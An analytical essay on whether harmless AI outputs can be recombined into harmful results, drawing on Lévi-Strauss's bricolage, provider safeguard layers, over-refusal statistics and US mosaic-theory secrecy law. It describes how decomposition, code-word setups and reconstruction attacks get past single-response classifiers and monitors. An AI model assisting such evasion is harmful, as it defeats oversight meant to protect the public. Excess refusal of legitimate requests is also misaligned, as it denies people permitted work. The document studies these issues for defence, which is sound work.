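# Bricolage and AI misuse: can harmless outputs be recombined into something harmful?

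## The question and how AI outputs are checked

Bricolage is making something from a stock of things already at hand, none of them made for the purpose. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss gave the word this sense in 1962, contrasting the bricoleur, who works this way, with the engineer, who starts from a project and obtains materials and tools for it. The idea may also be useful for thinking about how people misuse artificial intelligence. Suppose someone asks an AI model for several things and receives only benign outputs, meaning responses that a reasonable reviewer would allow after seeing each one alone. The person then combines them into something the reviewer would have stopped. Can harmless answers add up to something harmful, and does the idea of bricolage help anyone see when?

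Recombination means putting several outputs together into a whole that none of them contains, and the assembler is the person or program that does it. AI companies already plan for recombination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a model the company released in September, lists among its threats a user who combines "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. No established literature applies the concept of bricolage to AI misuse, so its use here is a trial. The concept is useful only if it identifies cases that we would miss by simply describing misuse as splitting up a task.

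### General-purpose models and dual-use answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes general-purpose AI systems as programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform many tasks rather than just one. It distinguishes a model from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components to one or more models, such as GPT-5. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Other companies can build on the same model. The European Commission notes that general-purpose models are used in a wide range of AI systems, so a model's developer may never deal with the person who reads the answer.

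Because of this generality, most outputs are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Tax software produces tax returns, whereas a general-purpose model produces letters, translations, calculations and code, and very little in these outputs determines what they are used for. A bank or a fraudster could use a polite letter asking a customer to confirm an address equally well.

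Safety researchers usually reserve the term for a narrower set of requests, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the harmful use is serious. Even for these requests, models are poor at adjusting their help to the user's purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stayed the same and only the apparent intent changed, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. They scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and gave any unsafe answer zero. The best of 20 models averaged 0.56. Models were also less likely to stay safe across a whole set when the task was to explain or troubleshoot something than when it was to write a plan or procedure. An AI model graded the answers, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. The pattern still matters for recombination, because a part of a larger harmful task will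 often look like a request to explain or fix something, and seldom like a plan for the whole.

### The layers of checking

Providers check outputs in several layers, and the important difference for recombination is how much material each layer examines. A single-response check is any safeguard that judges one request or response without examining the user's other requests.

The layer closest to the model is refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from the simplest version, a yes-or-no decision based on the user's apparent intent. They put two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material to an older model, o3. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. The replacement, which OpenAI used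 for GPT-5, rewards the model during training according to the content of its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little. For a dual-use request, the best strategy is often a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. Both scores rest on one prompt and one final response, and the formula doesn't account for how someone might later combine that response with other material. In use, the trained model does read the earlier turns of a conversation, and OpenAI tests it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message typically reveals the intent. But a new conversation ordinarily starts without the turns from previous ones.

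Classifiers are smaller programs, separate from the model, that sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example), had its Claude model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. With the classifiers in place, the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%. Each classifier evaluates its own side of the exchange, so these are also single-response checks.

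Checking requests and answers separately turned out to be a weakness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an answer can look innocent on its own when the request has set up code words for it. In January 2026 the company replaced the two separate checks with one that reads the answer together with what prompted it. How far this goes beyond judging single responses depends on how much context the classifier receives. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refers to the full conversational context, which would include earlier requests from the same conversation. A version that received only the latest request and its answer would still miss those earlier requests.

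Monitors that cover a whole conversation read more, but they can still judge each response separately. For example, OpenAI runs a two-tier monitor on all conversations with GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier picks out content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether a single response falls into a forbidden category. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and judges them together. OpenAI's "safety context" is closer to this, since it gathers warning signs across separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has also widened the context its monitors receive for users it considers high-risk.

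Reviewing a whole account covers more than the other checks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one click is not enough to tell which. Their method uses a model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for a single user, so that hundreds of interactions fit into one report. Each report includes a harm rating, and staff read the worrying ones along with the original exchanges. Anthropic staff checked the summaries of single interactions and found that 96% were accurate enough to judge harm from. The method's weakness is that it usually leads to a warning or a ban only after the user has received the answers. The provider can still use some of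 what it learns to limit later answers. OpenAI, for example, can switch a suspect account to a version of the model's behaviour that refuses more dual-use requests.

Providers cannot always keep the records that this kind of review needs. For example, OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. It adds checks on individual requests for these customers, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

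### False blocks

A provider that makes its single-response checks stricter to deal with recombination risks more false blocks, which are refusals of legitimate requests by a safeguard. A false block affects the user the same way whichever layer caused it, so *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts every harmless prompt that fails to get an answer. One safeguard in its tests, an added instruction that primed the model to refuse, stopped no attacks and left 39% of a matched set of harmless prompts unanswered, compared with 8% without any safeguard.

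Most false blocks can come from outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive refusal. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself declined a further 6.2%. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests. Anthropic admitted that an early prototype of its classifiers might have been impractical to deploy. Its 2025 classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 system had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real use.

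Fractions of a percent matter because misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 requests in every million are harmful and that a check catches 95 of them. If it also stops 0.38% of the harmless requests, it blocks about 3,800 of them, or 40 for every harmful one it catches. At 0.05%, it blocks about 500, or roughly five for each harmful one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes the general point that a company can in practice stop or escalate only a small fraction of benign traffic. Its tests nevertheless allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, 200 times the rate Anthropic reports from production. A monitor that does well in those tests might be useful for selecting cases for closer review, but it could be unusable as an automatic block.

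Anthropic lowered its rate by sending suspicious cases for a closer look. A first check that needs little computing power screens everything and passes what it flags to a more accurate classifier, so a wrong flag at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not itself cause a refusal.

Stricter safeguards still block some legitimate work. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model. Between the two models, the share of harmless biology requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. In cybersecurity, safeguards also affect defenders, who often need to build a working demonstration of a flaw to judge how urgently it needs repair. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme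 for users whom OpenAI has vetted. Vetting changes who receives the answers, but they remain just as dual-use.

Checking each response more strictly is an indiscriminate way to prevent recombination. The parts are benign outputs, so a check strict enough to block them would also block the same answers for everyone who wants them for ordinary reasons.

### A payroll example

A payroll database shows the whole problem in two sums. Suppose that the database returns only totals, and only for groups of ten or more people, so that nobody can look up a colleague's pay. A snooper asks what eleven named people earn together, and the answer is 660,000. The snooper then asks about the same group without Ann, and the answer is 595,000. Both groups are large enough and both answers are within the rule. Ann earns

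660,000 − 595,000 = 65,000.

*The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, describes a similar case at an invented college with twelve employees, whose database answered questions only about groups of two to ten. The five women earned $90,000 in total. One of them was the only female computer science professor, and the other four earned $75,000, so her salary had to be $15,000. Denning, Denning and Schwartz concluded that severe limits on group size would make such a database useless for statistics and still not protect individual records. If Ann's employer raises the minimum to fifty, the snooper can still ask about fifty-one people and then about the fifty without Ann. The higher minimum would not protect her, and it would cause a false block by stopping the manager of a team of twenty from finding out the team's wage bill.

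Tricking the database into stating Ann's salary would be a different kind of attack. The AI equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it should refuse, and much safety testing looks for jailbreaks. To test its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a universal jailbreak only if one technique drew detailed answers to all ten. The 183 testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. Every success in a test like that produces a forbidden answer, which a better classifier could have caught. The payroll snooper does the subtraction on a notepad, so the figure 65,000 appears in neither response. A classifier could therefore score perfectly on Anthropic's ten questions and still let both totals through.

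Recombining harmless outputs and jailbreaking can look alike. Anthropic reports "reconstruction attacks", in which the attacker hides a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them back together. Despite the name, this is mostly jailbreaking, because the model itself gives the forbidden answer.

The snooper's method is a kind of recombination called decomposition, which starts from a goal, divides it into parts and requests each part separately. Pramod and colleagues define it as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful aim, though no single request does. The snooper wanted Ann's salary before asking anything and chose both groups to get it, and so is closer to Lévi-Strauss's engineer than to the bricoleur.

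In another version of the story, a payroll clerk asks for the same two totals, the first for a budget memo and the second for a report on staff turnover, with no other purpose in mind. Months later, the clerk notices that the two groups differ by one person and subtracts one total from the other. Ann loses just as much privacy, but this is bricolage because the clerk used numbers already on hand. A monitor that looks for a plan behind the requests could catch the snooper but not the clerk, who had no plan when making them. A monitor that works out what the two totals reveal together would refuse the second total to both, even though the clerk only wanted it to finish the turnover report.

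## What Lévi-Strauss meant by bricolage, and what it would predict

Lévi-Strauss (1962) discusses bricolage in only a few pages of *The Savage Mind*, introducing the bricoleur about halfway through the first chapter. A London Review of Books review of *Wild Thought*, the 2021 retranslation, calls the book "forbidding" and says that people outside anthropology know it mostly for the bricoleur. The older English title is misleading, because *sauvage* here means wild as in a wild flower, and Lévi-Strauss was writing about how any human mind works when no specialised method has trained it.

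The first translation, published in 1966, had a poor reputation from the start, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called it "execrable". The bricolage passage may be better than that reputation suggests. According to The New York Review of Books, Rodney Needham, another anthropologist, compared the first chapter, which contains the passage, with the French word by word and found only a few unimportant slips. But Needham had worked on the translation, so he was not a neutral judge.

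### An analogy for mythical thought

In the first chapter, Lévi-Strauss argues that people without modern science take an interest in more than what they can eat or use, and that they classify far more than they need to. The Hanunóo of the Philippines, for example, sort insects into 108 named categories, 13 of them for ants and termites. Indigenous peoples in the north-eastern United States and Canada had a name for each genus of reptile, although they ate no snakes and used reptiles for little except a few charms.

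He then asks why, if Neolithic people already had a scientific attitude, several thousand years passed before modern science appeared. They had developed pottery, weaving, farming and the domestication of animals, which must have taken centuries of observation and experiment. He answers that there are two kinds of scientific thinking. One stays close to what the senses present, such as colours, tastes and shapes, while the other works at a distance from it. Myth and magic belong to the first kind. Lévi-Strauss considers the two kinds parallel ways of gaining knowledge and denies that one is an early stage of the other, though he accepts that modern science gets better results.

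Lévi-Strauss describes mythical thought as an intellectual form of bricolage to help modern readers imagine this older kind of thinking. Someone who thinks in myths has to deal with every new question using the same mixed and limited repertoire, because nothing else is available. Lévi-Strauss's French readers knew people who worked like this with wood and metal. The translators found no exact English word for such a person and suggested "a kind of professional do-it-yourself man".

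In this passage, Lévi-Strauss uses bricolage as an analogy to explain myth. He wasn't offering a theory of technology or crime. Applying the idea to AI misuse treats his analogy as a claim about how people make things, and he gives little evidence for such a claim. His examples of practical bricolage are a postman's home-built palace, the stage sets of the film-maker Georges Méliès and a house in Dickens's *Great Expectations*. His account of myth doesn't depend on his being right about any of them. Any prediction about AI drawn from the passage is therefore a hypothesis that no findings yet support.

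The verb *bricoler* once described a sideways movement in games, hunting and riding, such as a ball rebounding or a horse swerving around an obstacle. Lévi-Strauss keeps some of this sense when he writes that the bricoleur uses "devious means" compared with a craftsman, where "devious" means roundabout rather than dishonest.

### From the stock to the finished object

The bricoleur works from a finite stock of whatever happens to be at hand. The stock is mixed because it built up from leftovers of old jobs, pieces of things the bricoleur took apart and whatever else came along, with no single project determining what went into it. The bricoleur keeps things on the principle that "they may always come in handy". Each item is specialised enough that the bricoleur can manage without the equipment of every trade, but not so specialised that it has only one use.

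When a job comes up, the bricoleur first looks back over the stock and considers what each thing in it could contribute. Lévi-Strauss gives the example of a cube of oak, which could be a wedge to make up for a pine plank that is too short, or a pedestal that shows off the grain and polish of the old wood. The first use depends on the cube's size and the second on its material. Someone who examined the cube closely could learn that it suits both uses, but not which one it will be put to.

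But the cube's original purpose and any later alterations have fixed some of its features, which limit how it can be used next. Lévi-Strauss calls such elements "pre-constrained" and compares them to the elements of myth, which come from a language where they already have a meaning. Each choice also changes the whole design, because if the cube goes under the plank, something else has to serve as the pedestal.

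The finished object is therefore never quite what the bricoleur had in mind. It is a compromise between the stock and the project, which was "a mere sketch" to begin with. The parts go into the object unchanged, and only their arrangement is new. Lévi-Strauss quotes the anthropologist Franz Boas, who wrote that people seem to build mythological worlds, shatter them and make new ones from the fragments. Lévi-Strauss adds that old ends become new means. For example, a pedestal made for its own sake can later be used to hold a door open.

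### The engineer

The bricoleur uses one set of tools and materials for everything, whereas the engineer obtains them for each project, so in theory there are as many sets as kinds of project.

Lévi-Strauss also describes the contrast in terms of signs and concepts. He takes his idea of a sign from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a sign links an image to a concept. A sign is concrete, like an image, but it can stand for something else, as a concept can. Its history limits how many things it can stand for, whereas a concept has no such limit. If a shelf needs support, an engineer can use the concept of a load to specify any material that will bear it, including one from outside the workshop or one that nobody has made yet. A bricoleur can only rearrange what is in the workshop, so he looks at the oak and the pine there and considers what each could be used for.

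Lévi-Strauss then weakens this contrast, calling the difference "less absolute than it might appear". Engineers also have limited means, and they have to begin with a catalogue of the knowledge and techniques that their period provides. The remaining difference is in their attitude to limits. The engineer is always trying to get past the constraints of the time, while the bricoleur, "by inclination or necessity", stays within them.

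This gives two tests for telling the bricoleur from the engineer. The first is whether the maker obtained the parts for this particular project, and the second is whether the maker tries to get past the limits on what is available. In a workshop the two tests usually give the same answer, but someone using an AI model could easily be an engineer by the first test and a bricoleur by the second.

### Derrida and Johnson

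The best-known objection comes from a 1966 lecture by the philosopher Jacques Derrida, included in *Writing and Difference* (2001). Derrida argues that if bricolage means borrowing one's concepts from an inherited language, everyone who speaks or writes is a bricoleur. A true engineer, the opposite of the bricoleur, would have to construct an entire language from nothing. Nobody can do that, so "the engineer is a myth", which Derrida adds was probably invented by the bricoleur. If engineers and scientists are also bricoleurs, the contrast that gave the word its meaning breaks down.

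Derrida's main example is Lévi-Strauss himself. In his first book, Lévi-Strauss separated nature, which is universal, from culture, which consists of rules that vary between societies. He then found that the prohibition of incest is both a rule and universal. He kept using the distinction as a tool, though he no longer believed it was strictly true. Derrida considers this bricolage with concepts.

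Derrida's objection succeeds against the idea of an engineer who borrows nothing. But Lévi-Strauss had already conceded that no such engineer exists. He still claimed a difference of degree, and the objection is much weaker against that claim. It is also an argument about language, where borrowing is unavoidable. With a piece of wood, there is an ordinary answer to whether someone bought it for the job or found it in the shed. Derrida himself did not think all borrowing was alike, and wrote in *Of Grammatology* that "all bricolages are not equally worthwhile" (quoted in the Office of Uncertainty Research's *Statement 47*). McGrady (2017), in *The bricolage of a myth*, argues that the popular story of Derrida's lecture unseating Lévi-Strauss has itself become a myth, and that both men's work is more nuanced.

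Still, Derrida identified a real danger in using the idea. If bricolage covers every use of borrowed material, it will fit every misuse of AI and would not help predict anything about them. A useful definition must include some cases and exclude others, on grounds that an investigator could check.

Johnson's 2012 article *Bricoleur and Bricolage* returns to the technical side of the idea, which Derrida's argument about language leaves mostly untouched. Johnson reads the contrast between bricoleur and engineer as partly a product of its time, reflecting post-war assumptions about science and technology, especially nuclear science. Johnson sees bricolage as part of modern technological development, not just a survival from traditional crafts. This makes it easier to justify looking for bricolage in software, where there would be little reason to expect it if Lévi-Strauss was right that industrial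 societies tolerate it only as a hobby. But a wider concept also brings back Derrida's problem, because the more engineers we count as bricoleurs, the less we learn by calling any of them one.

### Who is the bricoleur when someone uses a language model?

Other fields have used the word for decades, but not to make predictions. In cultural theory, as Edgar and Sedgwick explain in *Bricolage*, it refers to the way subcultures challenge the dominant culture by taking things from it and changing their meaning, for instance by combining them ironically. This is perhaps the closest existing use to misuse, since the original makers would have disliked the new purpose. Derrida, too, doubted that the bricoleur was always peaceful, and pointed out that a *bricole* was first a machine for war or hunting. In remix studies, which deals with works made out of other works, Markham (2017), in *Bricolage*,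 treats it as a way of knowing and describes the essay itself as a bricolage of the author's education and the resources at hand. Markham recommends Johnson's article to readers who want a different account.

Recent writing about AI disagrees on who or what the bricoleur is. Some of it belongs to a wider revival of structuralism, which Lévi-Strauss brought into anthropology. Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) discusses the scholar Leif Weatherby, who wants to return to the structuralist view of language as a system of signs that mostly refer to other signs. On that view, a large language model is a working example of the theory. A blog post by ainoya, *The Stochastic Bricoleur*, treats the model as the bricoleur because it recombines existing fragments within a closed set. The post limits this claim mainly to models without tools, since search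 and other tools bring in outside material. Orange Pill Wiki's *Bricolage*, a much slighter piece, gives the role to the user, who has to sort and combine the code, suggestions and prose that the model produced.

When harmless outputs are recombined into something harmful, the bricoleur has to be the user or a program the user has set up to combine them. If the model combined them, the harmful result would appear in its answer, where a check of that single response could catch it.

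### Four predictions

Suppose, then, that the user is a bricoleur and that benign outputs are at least part of the stock. Lévi-Strauss's description yields four predictions:

1. Inspecting a part does not reveal what someone will use it for.
2. The harm can lie wholly in the arrangement of the parts.
3. The stock shapes the aim, so the result only approximates what the maker first wanted.
4. Makers start from what they have, and not from a plan.

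Lévi-Strauss is not much help with testing these predictions. According to the London Review of Books, he analysed myths by writing their elements on index cards and shuffling the cards in a large grid until he noticed connections, a method that no other researcher could repeat precisely. We therefore need to decide in advance what would count against each prediction.

The oak cube is the basis for the prediction about inspection. Applied to AI, it means that a reviewer who saw one answer that had served in a misuse, next to a similar answer that had served an ordinary purpose, could not tell which was which. How much a reviewer learns from a part can be written as a ratio:

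odds of harm after seeing the part = odds before × (frequency of the part in harmful projects ÷ its frequency in harmless ones)

If the part is equally common in both kinds of project, the ratio is 1 and the part doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. But Lévi-Strauss's parts are pre-constrained, and some are more specialised than others, so the ratio will often be higher than 1. Even a high ratio may not help much when misuse is rare. At the earlier rate of 100 harmful requests in every million, if a certain kind of answer is 100 times as common in harmful projects as in harmless ones, about 99 of every 100 people who ask for it will still have a harmless purpose.

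It would count against this prediction if reviewers in a blind test could reliably pick out misused answers while rejecting few others. The test would mix answers from known misuse with ordinary answers and leave out the surrounding conversations. The ordinary answers would have to be closely matched, so that reviewers had to tell a piece of networking code from other networking code, since telling it from a cake recipe would prove nothing.

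The prediction that harm can lie wholly in the arrangement comes from Lévi-Strauss's claim that the parts go into the finished object unchanged. Ann's salary, in the payroll example, fits the prediction well, since neither total contained it. Other apparent cases could fail in two ways. A reasonable reviewer might have refused one of the parts, in which case the check made a mistake. Or the model's answers might be harmless, but the harm might come from something else the assembler brought, such as a stolen password or years of expertise, and not from the arrangement. A single case that avoids both problems is enough to establish the prediction, because the prediction is only that such harm is possible. If most apparent cases fail in one of these ways, real ones are rare, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding where to spend money on safeguards.

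If the stock shapes the aim, we would expect to find someone who wanted one thing, got something nearby from the model and changed the scheme to make use of it. The prediction fails if the finished product matches an aim the person had settled beforehand, and if the person kept asking for each part until it fit. A clumsy result is not enough to confirm the prediction, because engineers also fall short of their plans and clumsiness may only show a lack of skill. Bricolage predicts that the result will miss the original aim in a particular direction, towards whatever the stock made easy. This prediction is the hardest of the four to test, because investigators usually know what someone ended up doing and have to guess at what the person first intended.

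Lévi-Strauss's bricoleur is already "excited by his project" before turning to the stock, so the prediction about starting points shouldn't be taken too literally. The bricoleur has a job in mind but no specification for it, and deliberately searches a stock of parts, most of which were there before the job was. The payroll clerk who stumbled on Ann's salary had no project when collecting the parts, which makes the clerk a more extreme case than any Lévi-Strauss describes.

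In bricolage, the person has most of the parts before thinking of the harmful use. If the person formed the aim first and then requested the parts in roughly the order the task required, the case is decomposition and counts against the prediction. An investigator could often establish the order of events from dated chat logs, at least for the parts that came from a model.

### Parts made to order

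The main difficulty is that a language model makes parts to order. Someone who needs a formal 200-word letter in Portuguese can ask for exactly that and have it in seconds. The letter is much closer to what Lévi-Strauss says engineers use, materials and tools "conceived and procured for the purpose of the project", than to an old cube of oak that the bricoleur happens to find. If the letter is too stiff, the user can ask for a warmer one, whereas the bricoleur cannot make the oak two inches longer. A user who can get any part on request has no need to look back over a stock and little reason to settle for a compromise, so the predictions about aims and starting points both look doubtful.

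One answer is that users can order only what the model can and will supply. It refuses some requests and answers others only in general terms. A user who wanted the missing detail then has to give up, break the safeguard or make do with the permitted answers. In Lévi-Strauss's terms, a user who tries a jailbreak behaves like the engineer, who wants to get past the limits, while one who makes do stays within them, like the bricoleur. But if the user who makes do orders each permitted answer for a particular project, they are also obtaining parts for it, as an engineer does.

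Decomposition therefore gives the user parts made to order, as an engineer would have, but only from a range that someone else has restricted, as a bricoleur's is. How much the restriction shapes the user's aim depends on how often the user runs into it, and the range of permitted answers is enormous. If the idea of bricolage applies here, users should compromise and change their plans more when the model refuses a central part of the task than when it supplies everything. They should also do so more with weak models than with strong ones. A strong model can make a part that fits, so on this reasoning users will work more like engineers as AI improves, except where safeguards prevent it.

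The objection is also weaker when we look beyond a single session, because people keep what a model gives them. A folder of old scripts, saved answers and half-finished drafts is a stock in Lévi-Strauss's sense, even if its owner ordered every item in it for some purpose. His bricoleur uses the remains of earlier constructions, which were once parts of somebody's project. Someone misusing AI may also combine a model's answers with free software, public records and data bought from other criminals, most of which existed before the scheme did. We need to examine real cases to find out whether they look like this or like a person with a plan and a list of requests.

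### What "dual-use" already covers

Two of the four predictions may not need Lévi-Strauss's theory. If an output is dual-use, then almost by definition inspecting it will not reveal whether someone's purpose is legitimate or harmful. People who work on AI safety have been saying this for years without referring to his work.

The term "dual-use" does not by itself imply the prediction about arrangement, that harm can come from putting harmless things together. A kitchen knife is dual-use, and it can do harm without being combined with anything. But computer scientists had also reached that conclusion without drawing on anthropology, as Denning and colleagues did in 1979 with salary totals.

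Lévi-Strauss does add a modest refinement to the idea of "dual-use", which is usually a label that an item either has or lacks. Pre-constraint comes in degrees. An item's history rules out some uses and makes others more likely, so reviewers should do noticeably better with specialised parts than with general ones. The blind test could check this by comparing reviewers' scores on the two kinds of part.

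The other two predictions, that people change their aims to suit what they can get and that they begin with what they already have, do not follow from the idea of dual-use. The ordinary picture of misuse as splitting up a task implies the reverse, that a person starts with a fixed goal and then collects the pieces. These two predictions could therefore show that the concept is useful, but they are also the most vulnerable to the made-to-order objection. If real cases support only the predictions about inspection and arrangement, bricolage will just be a memorable name for something security researchers already knew.

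## Secrecy law: harmless facts that become secret together

Governments had to deal with harmless parts that form a harmful whole long before AI companies did. US rules on official secrets cover combinations of facts as well as single facts, and courts have argued about such combinations since the 1970s. This experience is relevant to the predictions about inspection and arrangement, and to the drawbacks of acting on them.

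### The rule on compilations

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying national security information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

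The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the classification system. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026, its director wrote that the order defines the rules. ISOO still lists its 2017 notice on compilations among its current guidance.

The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives the example of a satellite image of a field. The image alone may not need classification, but if someone adds the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit, the finished product can be highly classified.

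The first clause requires every item to be unclassified. If the orbit were already secret, the ordinary rules would protect any document that included it. A NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, repeats the test and defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing" unclassified items. That definition describes a bricoleur's stock quite well but is harder to apply to text that a model generates on request.

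The word "may" allows officials to classify a compilation but does not require it, so a compilation becomes classified only if someone with the authority to classify new information decides that it should be. According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, the 2017 notice explains when a compilation needs such a decision and who must make it.

Next, the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship. A hundred unclassified pictures of fields are still unclassified if they show only fields. Together, the image and the orbit could meet this requirement by showing when the satellite passes over and what it can see from there.

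That fact must meet the same standards as any other secret. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or military plans. The official must also reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. In this example, another country might learn when to hide its equipment. The order forbids classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

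The last clause excludes anything that an individual item already reveals. If the image had a caption describing the satellite's capabilities, the mistake would be leaving the caption unclassified, and the compilation would add nothing. Similarly, when AI outputs appear to be harmful only in combination, one of them may already be harmful by itself.

The rule applies only to compilations the government controls. A foreign analyst can still assemble the same information from published sources, and an agency worried about that has to keep one of the parts from becoming public.

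### Halkin v. Helms

The argument for withholding a part is known as the mosaic theory, a name AI researchers have since borrowed. It is much more demanding than the compilation rule, under which an official can see the whole compilation and can leave the separate items public. An agency relying on the mosaic theory withholds a single item because somebody else may have the others.

The best-known statement of the theory is in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international communications without warrants. One NSA programme, MINARET, monitored foreign electronic signals. Another, SHAMROCK, processed all telegrams entering or leaving the United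 States, which the agency obtained with the help of three telegraph companies. Other agencies had put about 1,200 Americans on the NSA's watchlists over the years.

The plaintiffs wanted the government to say whether the NSA had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused, invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The plaintiffs replied that a yes or no alone would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods.

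The court called that argument naive. Suppose two of the plaintiffs had written to the same foreign organisation, one by cable and the other by radio. If the NSA admitted acquiring the first message and denied acquiring the second, the organisation could guess which route was safe. As with the payroll totals, the information would be in the difference between the two one-word answers. The court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information".

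The appeals court upheld the privilege for both programmes after reading the government's secret evidence. This reversed part of the trial judge's ruling, which had rejected the claim for SHAMROCK because congressional investigators had already revealed so much about it. The plaintiffs could not continue without the answers.

The plaintiffs had also argued that if a person's name was on a watchlist, the court should presume that the NSA had acquired that person's messages. The court refused, partly because the computers might have selected messages that only mentioned the name. It held the plaintiffs' inference to a much higher standard than the foreign analyst's, for which a "reasonable danger" was enough. The difference shows how little evidence a mosaic claim needs, although there is a legal reason for it. The plaintiffs' inference would have counted against the defendants in a lawsuit,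 while the analyst's was a risk to be avoided.

### CIA v. Sims

The Supreme Court case *CIA v. Sims* (1985) involved MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966. Some of its researchers gave people drugs such as LSD without their knowledge, and at least two people died as a result of the programme. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, many of them unaware that the CIA was funding the work.

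In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the programme's grant proposals, its contracts and the names of those who had done the research. The Act gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. The CIA released the proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all the researchers, relying on a 1947 law that makes the agency's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods".

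The Supreme Court ruled that the researchers were intelligence sources. The names of their institutions did not identify them directly, but the CIA argued that those names could lead to the researchers. The Court agreed that someone familiar with the project could often deduce who they were from where the work was done. It held that the director may withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might enable an observer to identify a source.

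Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the Court's result but not its reasoning. He accepted that an agency may need to protect a harmless-looking fact that leads to a source. But he objected to the Court's definition of a source, which covered anyone who provided information related to the CIA's intelligence work, whether or not they had been promised confidentiality. In his view, adding every fact that might identify such a person made the protected class "boundless".

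Marshall also pointed out that the CIA had avoided the stricter test, under which it would have had to show that releasing the researchers' names would damage national security. The agency had once classified the lists of names but later declassified them, and it refused the trial court's repeated invitations to rely on the exemption for classified records.

### Pozen's critique

In 2005 the Yale Law Journal published *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* by David Pozen, then a law student. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Free Government Information, Pozen thought the theory, which holds that harmless facts can combine into something important, was essentially valid, but that the government applied it in overbroad ways that nobody could disprove. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) similarly separates the theory as a description of the world,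 which is uncontroversial, from its usual use in court as an argument for taking some action.

Such claims are hard to test. To refute the CIA's claim about a university, Sims would have had to show that no foreign service held the facts needed to get from the university to the researcher. Earlier disclosures don't help much either, because an agency can describe a fact as the first clue when little is public and as the last missing piece when a lot is. Sims and Wolfe could not get the names of 21 institutions even though the other 59 had already been named. The government had admitted in another case that the NSA acquired six of one man's messages, but the court in *Halkin* found nothing inconsistent in the government's refusal to say whether the NSA had acquired these plaintiffs' messages.

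Courts also tend to defer to a claim that the other side cannot refute. *Halkin* required "utmost deference" to the government on military secrets, and *Sims* gave the director's decisions "great deference". Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full appeals court to rehear *Halkin*, accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He noted that Congress had told judges in 1974 to decide for themselves whether documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act were properly classified. Under *Halkin*, a curious member of the public could therefore get a closer review than someone who needed the same information to defend a constitutional right.

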